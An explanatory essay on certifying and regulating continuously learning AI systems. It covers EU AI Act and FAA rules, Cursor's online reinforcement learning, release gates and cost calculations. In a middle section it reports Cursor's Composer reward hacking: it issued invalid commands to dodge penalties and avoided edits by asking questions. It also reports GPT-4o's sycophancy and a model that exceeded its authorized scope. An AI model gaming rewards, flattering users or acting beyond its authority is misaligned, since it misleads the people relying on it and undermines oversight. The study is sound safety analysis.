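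Under the EU's AI Act, a system classed as high-risk, such as one that screens job applicants, must go through a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's requirements, before anyone puts it on the market. A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment, according to myctrl.tools' reproduction of *Article 43.4*. For a system that continues to learn, though, a change doesn't count as substantial if the provider determined it in advance, at the first assessment, and included it in the technical documentation.

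Article 3(23) of the Act defines a modification as substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment, and if it either affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose. The European Commission's *Recital 128* page gives a change of operating system or software architecture as an example of a change that may affect compliance. It exempts continued learning ("automatically adapting how functions are carried out") only if the provider determined the changes beforehand and the first assessment covered them.

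The FDA's exemption depends on testing each change under an approved protocol, while the EU's depends on the first assessment having covered the change. Article 43(4) doesn't require a new test before each update. Under the EU rule, a hospital's robots could in principle learn every night under a single assessment, if the provider had set limits on what the learning could alter. That is close to the continuous regime, but the provider would still have to monitor the system after release and, under Article 15(4), reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into future learning.

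Much depends on how precisely a provider has to describe a change for it to count as determined in advance. "The robots will learn from experience" describes almost any future policy, whereas an assessor can check "The maximum speed will stay between 0.2 and 1 metre per second, and at most 1% of trips will go over budget." The Act requires a detailed description of the changes and of the measures that keep the system compliant, but it contains no numerical test. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), by the Brussels think tank CERRE, examines how the concept of substantial modification applies to a hiring system and to a medical device used alongside other AI systems.

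For many high-risk systems under the EU AI Act, the provider does the assessment itself, using its own data. For others, an independent organisation called a notified body does it and issues a certificate. The certificate confirms that the system meets the Act's requirements, but it does not include a statistical guarantee with an α and a δ.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, amended the Act in July 2026, partly because the technical standards for high-risk systems were late. Most of the high-risk duties now don't apply until 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, according to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (The National Law Review, July 2026). So there is no enforcement record yet to show how strictly authorities will interpret "determined in advance".

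The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of a safety component, which helps decide whether AI inside a product is high-risk. AI now counts as a safety component only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. A module that keeps the robots away from pedestrians would probably qualify, while one that only finds the fastest corridor probably wouldn't. A single neural network that does both is harder to classify.

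The European Union now also allows real-world testing of AI in regulated products, with safeguards. The original Act allowed it only for some high-risk systems. This change directly affects fresh calibration, which requires running a candidate policy among real people before anyone has approved it. The 2024 text required test subjects to give informed consent, which is easier to get from a patient in a trial than from everyone who walks down a corridor.

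### Aviation's line between learned and learning systems

Aviation regulators are the most cautious of the three. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first released its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* in August 2024, according to slides from the FAA (2024). The roadmap separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which continues to change in service.

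A designer can train a better version of a learned system on flight data, but each new version must go through safety assurance before use. The FAA acknowledges that this limits how often designers can update. If flying conditions move outside the range the designer originally considered, the aircraft's normal programme for monitoring safety in service deals with it. This process combines gated releases with separate monitoring for drift.

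The FAA concludes that it isn't possible to qualify each version of a learning system, so assurance would have to cover the learning process itself. It regards this as a research topic. New regulations may be necessary, for instance to require active performance monitoring or repeated certification.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has drawn the same boundary. Its 2024 concept paper on machine learning covers only models that engineers train offline and freeze before approval, and excludes learning in service. The AI Act's exception for learning systems doesn't change this, because aircraft mostly follow their own sectoral rules. According to the European Union, those rules will eventually include requirements equivalent to Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act. That range covers the article on feedback loops, but not Article 43(4), which exempts changes determined in advance.

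Even a frozen model is difficult to approve. Aviation engineers normally trace every part of a design to a requirement. Nobody can do that for the thousands of weights in a neural network, so the FAA suggests stress-testing the component extensively, then testing the system and the whole aircraft. It also wants designers to start with functions whose failure would have minor consequences.

Testing alone can't show that the most serious risks are low enough. The usual target for catastrophic failures on airliners is about one per billion flight hours. By the counting method used for the hospital, certifying that rate at δ = 5% would take about three billion hours without a failure. Engineers have always made up the difference by analysing the design, which is difficult to do for a learned system. The FAA's approval is therefore a judgement about a body of evidence, with no single α or δ.

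### New coding models every few hours

Software companies face few of these rules. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI models, updates some of those models many times a day by reinforcement learning on its users' reactions.

One of them, Tab, predicts a programmer's next edit and displays it as a suggestion. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, reports that Tab handles over 400 million requests a day. In a simplified version of its reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75 points, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If users would accept a suggestion with probability p, the expected reward for showing it is

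0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

This is positive only when p is above 25%, so training favors suggestions that users would accept more than a quarter of the time.

Cursor needs 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new checkpoint (a saved version of the model) and collect the data for the next training step. It releases so often because its training method, a policy gradient, only gives correct updates when the data come from the version being updated. For much the same reason, an old version's costs are a poor basis for certifying a new one.

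The resulting Tab model makes 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accept them at a 28% higher rate. Users therefore accept about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) but are interrupted less often. Jain doesn't describe any test that a checkpoint has to pass before users see it.

Cursor's other model, Composer, is an agent that edits files and runs commands. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle of about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens (pieces of text) from users' sessions with the current checkpoint, converts the users' reactions into rewards, and adjusts the model. It then runs the new checkpoint on its evaluation suites, including its own CursorBench, and deploys it if they show no significant regression.

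Jackson and colleagues also report A/B tests, which give different users different versions at the same time. Edits from the improved Composer 1.5 stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and responses came 10.3% faster. They don't give sample sizes or confidence intervals, and they present these results as evidence that the method works, not as a test that every checkpoint has to pass.

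### Two cases of reward hacking

A model trained by reinforcement learning may find ways to earn reward without doing what its designers wanted, which researchers call reward hacking. Jackson and colleagues describe two examples from Composer.

In the first case, Composer sometimes issued an invalid command to one of its tools, and Cursor left those examples out of the training data. Composer learned to issue invalid commands when it was likely to fail at a task, because doing so avoided a negative reward. Cursor solved this by counting invalid commands as failures. If the hospital ignored trips with missing logs, its policy could likewise learn to lose the log whenever a trip went badly.

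In the second case, part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made. Composer received no penalty for code it hadn't written, so it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Asking is often appropriate, but this reward never pushed the model back towards editing, and the share of responses with edits fell steeply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward.

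Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a greater risk with live users than in simulation, but is also more likely to be caught, because real users complain when the model doesn't help them. In their view, each hack becomes a kind of bug report. This depends on users noticing the problem and the operator recording their reaction. In the first case, the data pipeline discarded the examples that would have revealed the problem. Users are also unlikely to complain about harm they can't see, such as a security hole in code that otherwise works.

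### Regression checks and fresh calibration

Cursor's evaluation suites are a regression check, which runs a new version on known tasks to test whether it does worse than the previous one. Fresh calibration, by contrast, needs new episodes from the real task.

Suppose the hospital built a course of 200 staged trips, with mannequins stepping out of doorways, and ran every new version through it. The course would quickly reveal a version that no longer stops at doors. But a version with an overrun rate of 1%, five times version 1's rate of 0.2%, would have about a 40% chance of overrunning at most once on the course. A version could also match its predecessor on every staged trip and still startle real visitors.

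A regression check is still useful, because it is quick, puts nobody at risk and often shows what has gone wrong. Cursor could easily add fresh calibration, though, because Tab handles 400 million requests a day, or about 4,600 a second. The table shows how long Cursor would need to collect enough failure-free episodes for a certificate at δ = 5% if the new version ran all the traffic.

| Tolerated failure rate | Failure-free episodes needed | Hospital fleet | Cursor Tab |
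|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 14 hours | under a tenth of a second |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 6 days | under a second |
| One in a million | about 3 million | 16 years | 11 minutes |

With 5% of the traffic, the last test would take Tab about three and a half hours. Frequent releases wouldn't use up the error budget either. A release every five hours is about 1,750 a year, and under the shrinking shares described earlier, the year's last release would need only about 1,800 failure-free episodes at a 1% limit.

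These times are too optimistic because requests aren't independent. A programmer generates many in a row while working on the same file, and the users awake at one hour may differ from those awake six hours later. A sensible test would count users or sessions rather than requests, and last at least a full day.

It would also need an outcome that the operator can see quickly. Composer's users usually react within an hour of a suggested edit, but Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work on longer tasks, with feedback arriving every few hours or less often. The harm from a bad edit might not show up for months.

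### A gate that let a bad version through

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that had made the model excessively flattering and agreeable. Researchers call this fault sycophancy. OpenAI described what happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

Before release, OpenAI ran the update on its standard evaluation sets and on safety tests, and experienced staff tried it out in conversation. It then gave the update to a small share of users in an A/B test. Some of the expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway because the evaluations looked good and the users in the test seemed to like the model.

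OpenAI began rolling out the GPT-4o update on 24 April and finished the next day. By 27 April, it had concluded something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night as a temporary measure and began restoring the previous version on 28 April, which took about a day. All of ChatGPT's GPT-4o users were exposed to the update for several days, whereas a staged release would have limited exposure to a small share of them.

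Unlike Cursor's evaluation suites, the A/B test used fresh episodes run by the version being tested. It failed because it measured whether users liked the model, and people often like flattery, so the test was likely to favor sycophancy. Among other changes, OpenAI had also added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it believed had weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI's release process had no evaluation for sycophancy.

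This is as if the hospital's operator had measured how satisfied people were with their deliveries but never defined an episode cost. More trips would have made the estimate of satisfaction more precise without measuring that cost. OpenAI said afterwards that it would treat behavioral problems like this one as reasons to block a release, even when the A/B results looked good, and would offer some users an optional early test phase.

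### A gate that stopped a version

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the scope its users had authorized (Reuters, "OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports", September 2026, citing the *Wall Street Journal*).

It is easier to build a release test for scope violations than for sycophancy. Each run either stays within its authorized limits or doesn't, so OpenAI could count violations the way the hospital counts overruns. Rejecting a bad version also takes far less evidence than certifying a good one, because the test can end as soon as violations exceed the allowed number.

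It is harder to judge a decision to stop a version than a decision to release one. When OpenAI released a bad version of GPT-4o, users showed within days that it should not have passed the gate. But nobody outside the company will see how the shelved version of GPT-6.1 Astra would have behaved in ordinary use. The internal tests may have been harsher than real work, or they may have missed other problems.

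## Which deployments justify which regime?

The choice between gated releases and continuous updates depends mainly on six facts about a deployment: how bad a failed episode is, who bears the consequences, how many episodes arrive, how soon their outcomes are clear, how fast the environment changes, and whether the operator has a safe fallback. For example, OpenAI could hold back GPT-6.1 Astra because its customers already had other models to use. Some operators can't delay an update as easily or have little reason to.

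### Six facts about a deployment

Gated releases suit deployments that can cause irreversible harm. Under a long-run guarantee, bad episodes can cluster, and the rule becomes more cautious only afterwards. That is acceptable for code suggestions, because a programmer can ignore a poor one, but not for injuries. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) points out that rolling back to an old version restores only the software's state and can't repair a crushed object or a damaged gripper. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, suggests strict release gates for AI agents with high-impact tools and looser ones for read-only assistants. By that rule, Cursor's Composer needs a stricter gate than Tab, whose suggestions do nothing until the programmer accepts them.

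A long-run average is a fair measure when the same person experiences all the episodes. A programmer who sees thousands of suggestions gets both good and bad ones, but one patient's safe treatment does not help another who received an overdose. Continuous learning can also make the burden more uneven over time. Feng notes that feedback loops can make an initially fair algorithm increasingly unfair.

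The gate protects a minority only if it tests that group separately. Suppose a dialysis ward receives 5% of the robots' trips and 10% of those go over budget, compared with 0.5% elsewhere. The overall rate is 0.975%, so the version meets the 1% limit. To check that each of ten wards meets the limit, the hospital would need 299 trips in each with none over budget, or 2,990 in all. At 25 test trips a day, that takes about four months.

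A large number of episodes makes both regimes easier. Cursor could test a version of Tab almost instantly, so a gate delays updates least in the kind of deployment where continuous learning is also least dangerous. With 50 patients a week, there is little data for either learning or testing. Low volume still favors the gate, because updates based on a few patients are noisy and the operator has few episodes in which to notice a bad update.

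Late outcomes also favor the gate. A delay lengthens each test only once, but under adaptive conformal inference (ACI) it multiplies the number of misses that the guarantee allows. If doctors learn a patient's outcome after 30 days, about 214 more patients have started treatment by then. With a 1% target and the step size used earlier, ACI's guarantee would allow all of the first 642 patients, about three months of admissions, to be misses.

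Fast drift favors continuous learning, or at least some part of the system that adapts. If the fleet's best restart interval is five days and a test takes 25 days, every version the gate releases is already out of date. Feng cites changes in clinical practice and the patient population as reasons locked medical algorithms get worse.

The last consideration is whether the operator has a safe fallback. An operator who gates releases can keep running the current version, as long as it is still safe. A continuously updated policy needs a fallback from the start, such as a speed at which the robots are known to be safe. Without one, the long-run rules in the previous sections can't guarantee anything about harm, so the operator can only gate releases or not deploy.

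### The case against the gate

A gate can work perfectly and still leave the operator with a worse system. *When Validation Stops Learning* (Ma and Wu, 2026) demonstrates this with a simulated robot that pushes objects a set distance. Ten tasks arrive in sequence. The first two set up the policy, and each of the other eight brings an update that can damage existing skills. The gate checks that each update improves performance on the new task and doesn't lower success on protected old tasks by more than five percentage points.

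A gate based on Hoeffding's inequality needs 4,229 pairs of test episodes for each comparison. Three comparisons therefore take 25,374 episodes, even if the update doesn't change the old skills. An exact count of the pairs in which the two versions' results differ needs only 117 pairs per comparison to confirm that an old skill is unchanged.

Ma and Wu then gave each gate 2,000 test episodes per update and repeated the whole sequence 32 times.

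| Rule | Updates adopted | Final success rate | Average loss on old tasks, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen policy | 0% | 31.4% | 0 |
| Hoeffding gate | 0% | 31.4% | 0 |
| Exact paired gate | 37.1% | 59.6% | 0 |
| No gate, training on the new task only | 100% | 28.1% | 79.9 |
| No gate, training on old and new tasks together | 100% | 100% | 0 |

The exact gate made no observed errors, but it missed 60.4% of the chances to adopt a useful update. Training without a gate and mixing in old demonstrations gave the best result. About 6% of those updates did not meet the gate's criteria, but only because they improved the new task too little.

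The ungated results also depended entirely on the training method. Training on the new task alone left the robot worse than never updating it, and an operator may not know in advance which method will work. The simulation was easy, with one action per episode and a known label for each task. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* reports the opposite result for agents that rewrite a robot's control software. Accepting every revision made the robot worse within a few rounds. Keeping the current version unless a new one beat it raised success on simulated tasks from 51% to 67%, with 100 trial runs per round. Those trials compared versions but did not certify them, since even 100 runs without a failure would only show that the failure rate is below about 3%.

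### The case against continuous learning

The main objection to continuous learning is that the operator can never say how risky the current policy is. A fleet policy that lasts one night makes enough trips for a 1% certificate, but the policy is no longer in use by the time the operator has the certificate. With weekly updates and 50 patients a week, a week without a bad outcome only shows that the rate is below about 5.8%, and that result also applies to last week's policy.

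When something goes wrong, the operator also has to work out which of hundreds of short-lived policies caused it and whether later ones share the fault. Saving copies frequently helps, but the operator still has to test them.

Higher reward is often not a strong reason to accept this uncertainty. Feit and Berman (2018), in *Test & Roll*, study companies that try two options on some of their customers and then give the better one to everyone else. They calculate the test size that earns the most in total. With N customers, the best size for each group is at most

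√N × s / (2σ),

where s is how much results vary between customers and σ is how much the average result is expected to vary between options. They find that this single test does nearly as well as Thompson sampling, a bandit method that keeps adjusting how often it picks each option.

Suppose a hospital is comparing two dosing versions for 7,800 patients over three years, and s is ten times σ. The exact formula gives a test of about 373 patients per version. A conventional test with an 80% chance of detecting a difference of σ needs about 1,570 per version, regardless of the total number of patients. The smaller test picks the wrong version more often, but mostly when the two are nearly equal. The smaller test is suitable for choosing the version with the better average result but not for judging safety, because releasing a harmful version is a serious mistake even if its average result is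 good.

### How long a 1% certificate takes

The three deployments differ widely in how quickly they can collect evidence. The rate of code suggestions is the one Jain gives for Tab, while the dosing controller's 50 patients a week is an invented figure. For the controller, an episode is one patient's whole course of treatment, and it counts as bad if the patient has a serious reaction to a wrong dose.

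| Test for a 1% limit at δ = 5% | Code suggestions | Robot fleet | Dosing controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 episodes with no failures, all traffic | under a tenth of a second | 14 hours | 6 weeks |
| 628 episodes with up to two failures, part of the traffic | 3 seconds at 5% | 25 days at 5% | 25 weeks at 50% |
| About 15,000 episodes, all traffic | 3 seconds | 30 days | 5.8 years |

The last row uses the Hoeffding correction that Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues apply in their robot simulations. The choice of formula hardly matters for code suggestions, but it changes the length of the dosing controller's test from a few weeks to almost six years.

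A 1% limit is also too loose for serious reactions, because it would allow one every two weeks. A 0.1% limit requires 2,995 patients without a serious reaction, which takes 60 weeks if every patient gets the candidate.

### A break-even calculation

Suppose a new version is better than the old one by g dollars per episode. The system runs m episodes a day, and the new version stays useful for D days after the engineers freeze it. Without a gate, it would gain g × m × D over its lifetime. A gate delays the release by W days, so the operator loses g × m × W. Each of the n test episodes costs an extra c dollars, and the review costs F dollars. The release is worth making if

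g × m × D > g × m × W + n × c + F.

Solving for g gives the smallest gain per episode that pays for the release:

g = (n × c + F) / (m × (D − W)).

If the wait is as long as the version's useful life, no gain is large enough.

For the code model, the 12% improvement is the relative increase in acceptance rate that GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports for one new model. If the number of suggestions stays the same, programmers accept a suggestion on one request in ten, and each accepted suggestion saves a second of work worth one cent, the gain per request is 0.1 × 12% × $0.01, or $0.00012.

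The other costs, gains and lifetimes in the table are invented. Each fleet trip saves 18 seconds of a porter's time, valued at $40 an hour, and each test trip needs 15 minutes of supervision. Each test patient needs $200 of extra monitoring. The code test takes three seconds, but the operator waits a full day to include users in every time zone. The fleet's wait includes five days of review. The dosing controller's wait includes 30 days to observe the last outcomes and 30 days of review.

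| | Code suggestions | Robot fleet | Dosing controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes a day (m) | 400 million | 500 | about 7 |
| Useful life (D) | 90 days | 180 days | 3 years |
| Wait (W) | 1 day | 30 days | 236 days |
| Gain per episode (g) | $0.00012 | $0.20 | $50 |
| Extra cost per test episode (c), for 628 episodes | $0.01 | $10 | $200 |
| Review (F) | $1,000 | $2,000 | $50,000 |
| Gain after release | $4.3 million | $15,000 | $307,000 |
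| Cost of testing and review | $1,006 | $8,280 | $175,600 |
| **Break-even gain per episode** | **$0.00000003** | **$0.11** | **$29** |

All three releases are worth making, but the fleet's and the controller's margins are fairly small. If half the fleet's candidates failed, the fleet would need two tests per release on average, which would double both the cost and the wait. The break-even gain would then rise to about $0.28 a trip, more than the assumed $0.20.

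The calculation shows only whether a gated release is better than keeping the old version. To compare the gate with continuous learning, the operator must also estimate the harm that the gate prevents. Suppose that without a gate, the code model and the fleet update every night and the dosing controller every week. Suppose also that one update in 100 raises the rate of bad episodes by five percentage points until someone notices, and that a gate would stop every such update.

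| | Code suggestions | Robot fleet | Dosing controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updates over the useful life | 90 | 180 | 156 |
| Time until someone notices | 1 hour | 1 day | 45 days |
| Extra bad episodes expected | 750,000 | 45 | 25 |
| Cost of the gate, including the wait | $49,000 | $11,300 | $260,000 |
| **Gate pays if a bad episode costs more than** | **6.5 cents** | **$250** | **$10,400** |

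The figures in the last row are only as reliable as the assumptions behind them. If only one update in 1,000 were bad, each figure would be ten times as high.

### What the numbers imply for each deployment

For code suggestions, almost all of the gate's cost is the $48,000 lost during the one-day wait. A bad suggestion might waste two seconds, worth two cents, so a full-day gate isn't worth it. A one-hour gate costs about $3,000 and pays for itself if a bad suggestion costs more than 0.4 cents. The one-hour gate would miss faults that affect only people who work at other times of day, but the operator can undo most of the damage. Frequent releases with a very short gate are therefore better than a slow gate or none. Cursor's release cycle for Composer is close to this. For an agent that runs commands, a bad episode can cost far more than two cents, which justifies a longer test.

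The choice is close for the robot fleet. An over-budget trip usually means that someone had a robot near them for a few seconds too long, which costs almost nothing. But if one in 1,000 of these trips injured someone, at a cost of $250,000, the average cost per trip would be $250, the break-even point. The decision therefore depends on the injury rate, which a fleet this size can't measure in a reasonable time. That is a good reason to keep the gate, because the operator can make up for slower improvement but not for an injury.

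The dosing controller needs a gate if a bad episode leads to a death or to a hospital stay that costs more than about $10,000. But at a 0.1% limit, even a gated release isn't worth making. With half the patients on the candidate, the test and review would take about 900 days of the three-year lifetime. The release would have to gain about $460 per patient to break even, nine times the assumed gain. The hospital would do better to keep one version for years and let it adapt only within narrow limits.

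Some medical systems do learn continuously, such as the iLet Bionic Pancreas, an insulin pump system the FDA has cleared for people with type 1 diabetes aged six and over. It starts with only the user's body weight and learns that person's insulin needs over time. A sensor measures glucose continuously, so feedback arrives much faster than in the dosing example. The person who bears the errors also benefits from the learning. The FDA cleared the adaptive algorithm itself because it was substantially equivalent to a device already on the market, but that clearance does not guarantee a limit on the risk of each day's doses.

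The stakes are lower still in Oralytics, a phone app that prompts people to brush their teeth. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial in which 79 participants each used the app for 70 days. Twice a day, the algorithm decided whether to send each participant a prompt, and every Sunday it updated its policy with data from everyone. Certifying each weekly policy would have needed 299 separate people, nearly four times as many as the whole trial had.

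Continuous learning suited this trial because errors did little harm, not because the system had stronger guarantees. A bad decision meant an unnecessary notification or a missed reminder. The fallbacks were just as harmless. If the system couldn't build a new schedule, it chose each prompt with a 50% chance, and if a phone didn't receive the new schedule, it used the previous one. The researchers fixed these rules in advance so that the trial could run without improvised changes. *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (2024) describes the automatic monitoring system built for the same algorithm.

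### A background learner with gated releases

An operator can also combine the regimes. In the simplest mixed design, a copy of the policy learns continuously but never controls anything. Engineers periodically freeze a snapshot of it and test the snapshot on fresh episodes before release. Each released version then has the same certificate as in the ordinary gated regime, and the learner's mistakes harm no one while it trains. But the learner learns only from what the released version does, so it has little evidence about actions that version never takes.

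Jackson and colleagues describe a published system of this kind at Cursor, although its evaluation suites don't give a certificate.

The operator also has to choose a reference version to compare each snapshot with. Ma and Wu give the example of a skill that rises from 30% success to 90% and then falls to 26%. A gate that always compares with the original version would allow the fall, because 26% is within five points of 30%. They replace the reference with a newer version only when the test data show, with the required confidence, that the newer one is at least as good. This protects improvements that the test has confirmed, but not those too small for it to detect.

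Feng's learning-to-approve is a looser version of this design that limits only the average loss. Feng excludes systems that predict a treatment's effect, because nobody can observe what would have happened to the same patient without it. Her method therefore doesn't directly cover a controller that learns which dose works best.

### A frozen policy with an online threshold

Another option is to freeze the policy and change only one setting as conditions drift. In a hospital, for example, the network that steers the robots would stay fixed while the speed rule from conformal decision theory adjusted their maximum speed. The rule would react to a new ward within a day, without retraining the network.

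This keeps only the long-run guarantee, and only if some speed is slow enough to be safe. The hospital can keep more of the original certificate by certifying the policy at its highest permitted speed and never letting the rule exceed it. The 1% limit then holds as long as conditions in the hospital don't change and slower robots are never riskier. That second condition isn't certain in a crowded corridor.

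An online threshold keeps moving even when nothing changes, which makes the miss rate fluctuate. Gui and colleagues show that shrinking ACI's steps over time reduces this fluctuation but doesn't eliminate it. If the steps shrink enough that the average error is guaranteed to fall like 1/√T, the total error in the round-by-round miss rate still grows like T^0.75. Over 10,000 rounds, that is about 1,000, ignoring constants, compared with 100 for the best method under the same guarantee. A fleet that rarely changes should therefore adjust its threshold in small steps.

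*RoboAda* (2026) uses a frozen policy on robots whose bodies have changed in ways the camera can't see, so the same command produces a different movement. The policy still plans the movements, and a separate layer uses the robot's sense of its own position to choose commands that will carry out the plan. In simulation, this raised the success rates of five frozen policies under every change tested. But a higher success rate doesn't guarantee a limit on harm, and changing the commands changes how the robot moves, so an operator would have to certify the policy and the adaptive layer together.

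### Learning inside a certified range

The third design lets the policy keep learning but limits how far it can move from a safe reference policy. Suppose the reference goes over budget on 0.2% of trips, and the new policy is never more than five times as likely as the reference to produce any given trip. The new policy then goes over budget on at most 1% of trips, as long as the environment responds to each action as before. It also can't do anything the reference never does.

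The limit has to apply to whole trips, because small changes in the probability of each decision multiply. If a robot makes 900 decisions per trip and the new policy can be 1% more likely than the reference to make each one, a whole trip can become about 7,700 times as likely as under the reference.

The worst-case limit of five is stricter than necessary if the new policy mostly uses its extra freedom for harmless actions. *Conformal Policy Control* uses data from the safe policy to find how much freedom the new one can have. At each decision, the system draws actions from the new policy until it gets one that is not too unlikely under the safe policy. The method limits the expected risk of each update, even with small samples, but an individual calibration sample can still be misleading.

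*High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (Guo, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) presents a method meant to keep risk within a limit in each round, except with probability δ. A setting with a fixed list of possible values controls how the new policy chooses its actions. The method estimates the risk at every value, adds a margin for the largest likely underestimate, and permits only the values that still meet the limit. It kept risk within the limit in tests on answering questions safely and filtering medical claims. But the guarantee is only asymptotic, meaning it becomes exact as the number of rounds grows, so it is weakest at the start. The method also assumes that the distribution of situations the system faces doesn't change.

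These methods suit one-step decisions, such as which answer to give. For the hospital's robots, whose actions affect what happens next, a simpler version would let the policy learn only a few settings, such as speed and distance from people, within set ranges. The engineers would test combinations of these settings before release, including those with every setting at an extreme, and the robots could then learn within the ranges. If the tests covered the riskiest combination and the hospital didn't change, every policy the learner could reach would meet the limit.
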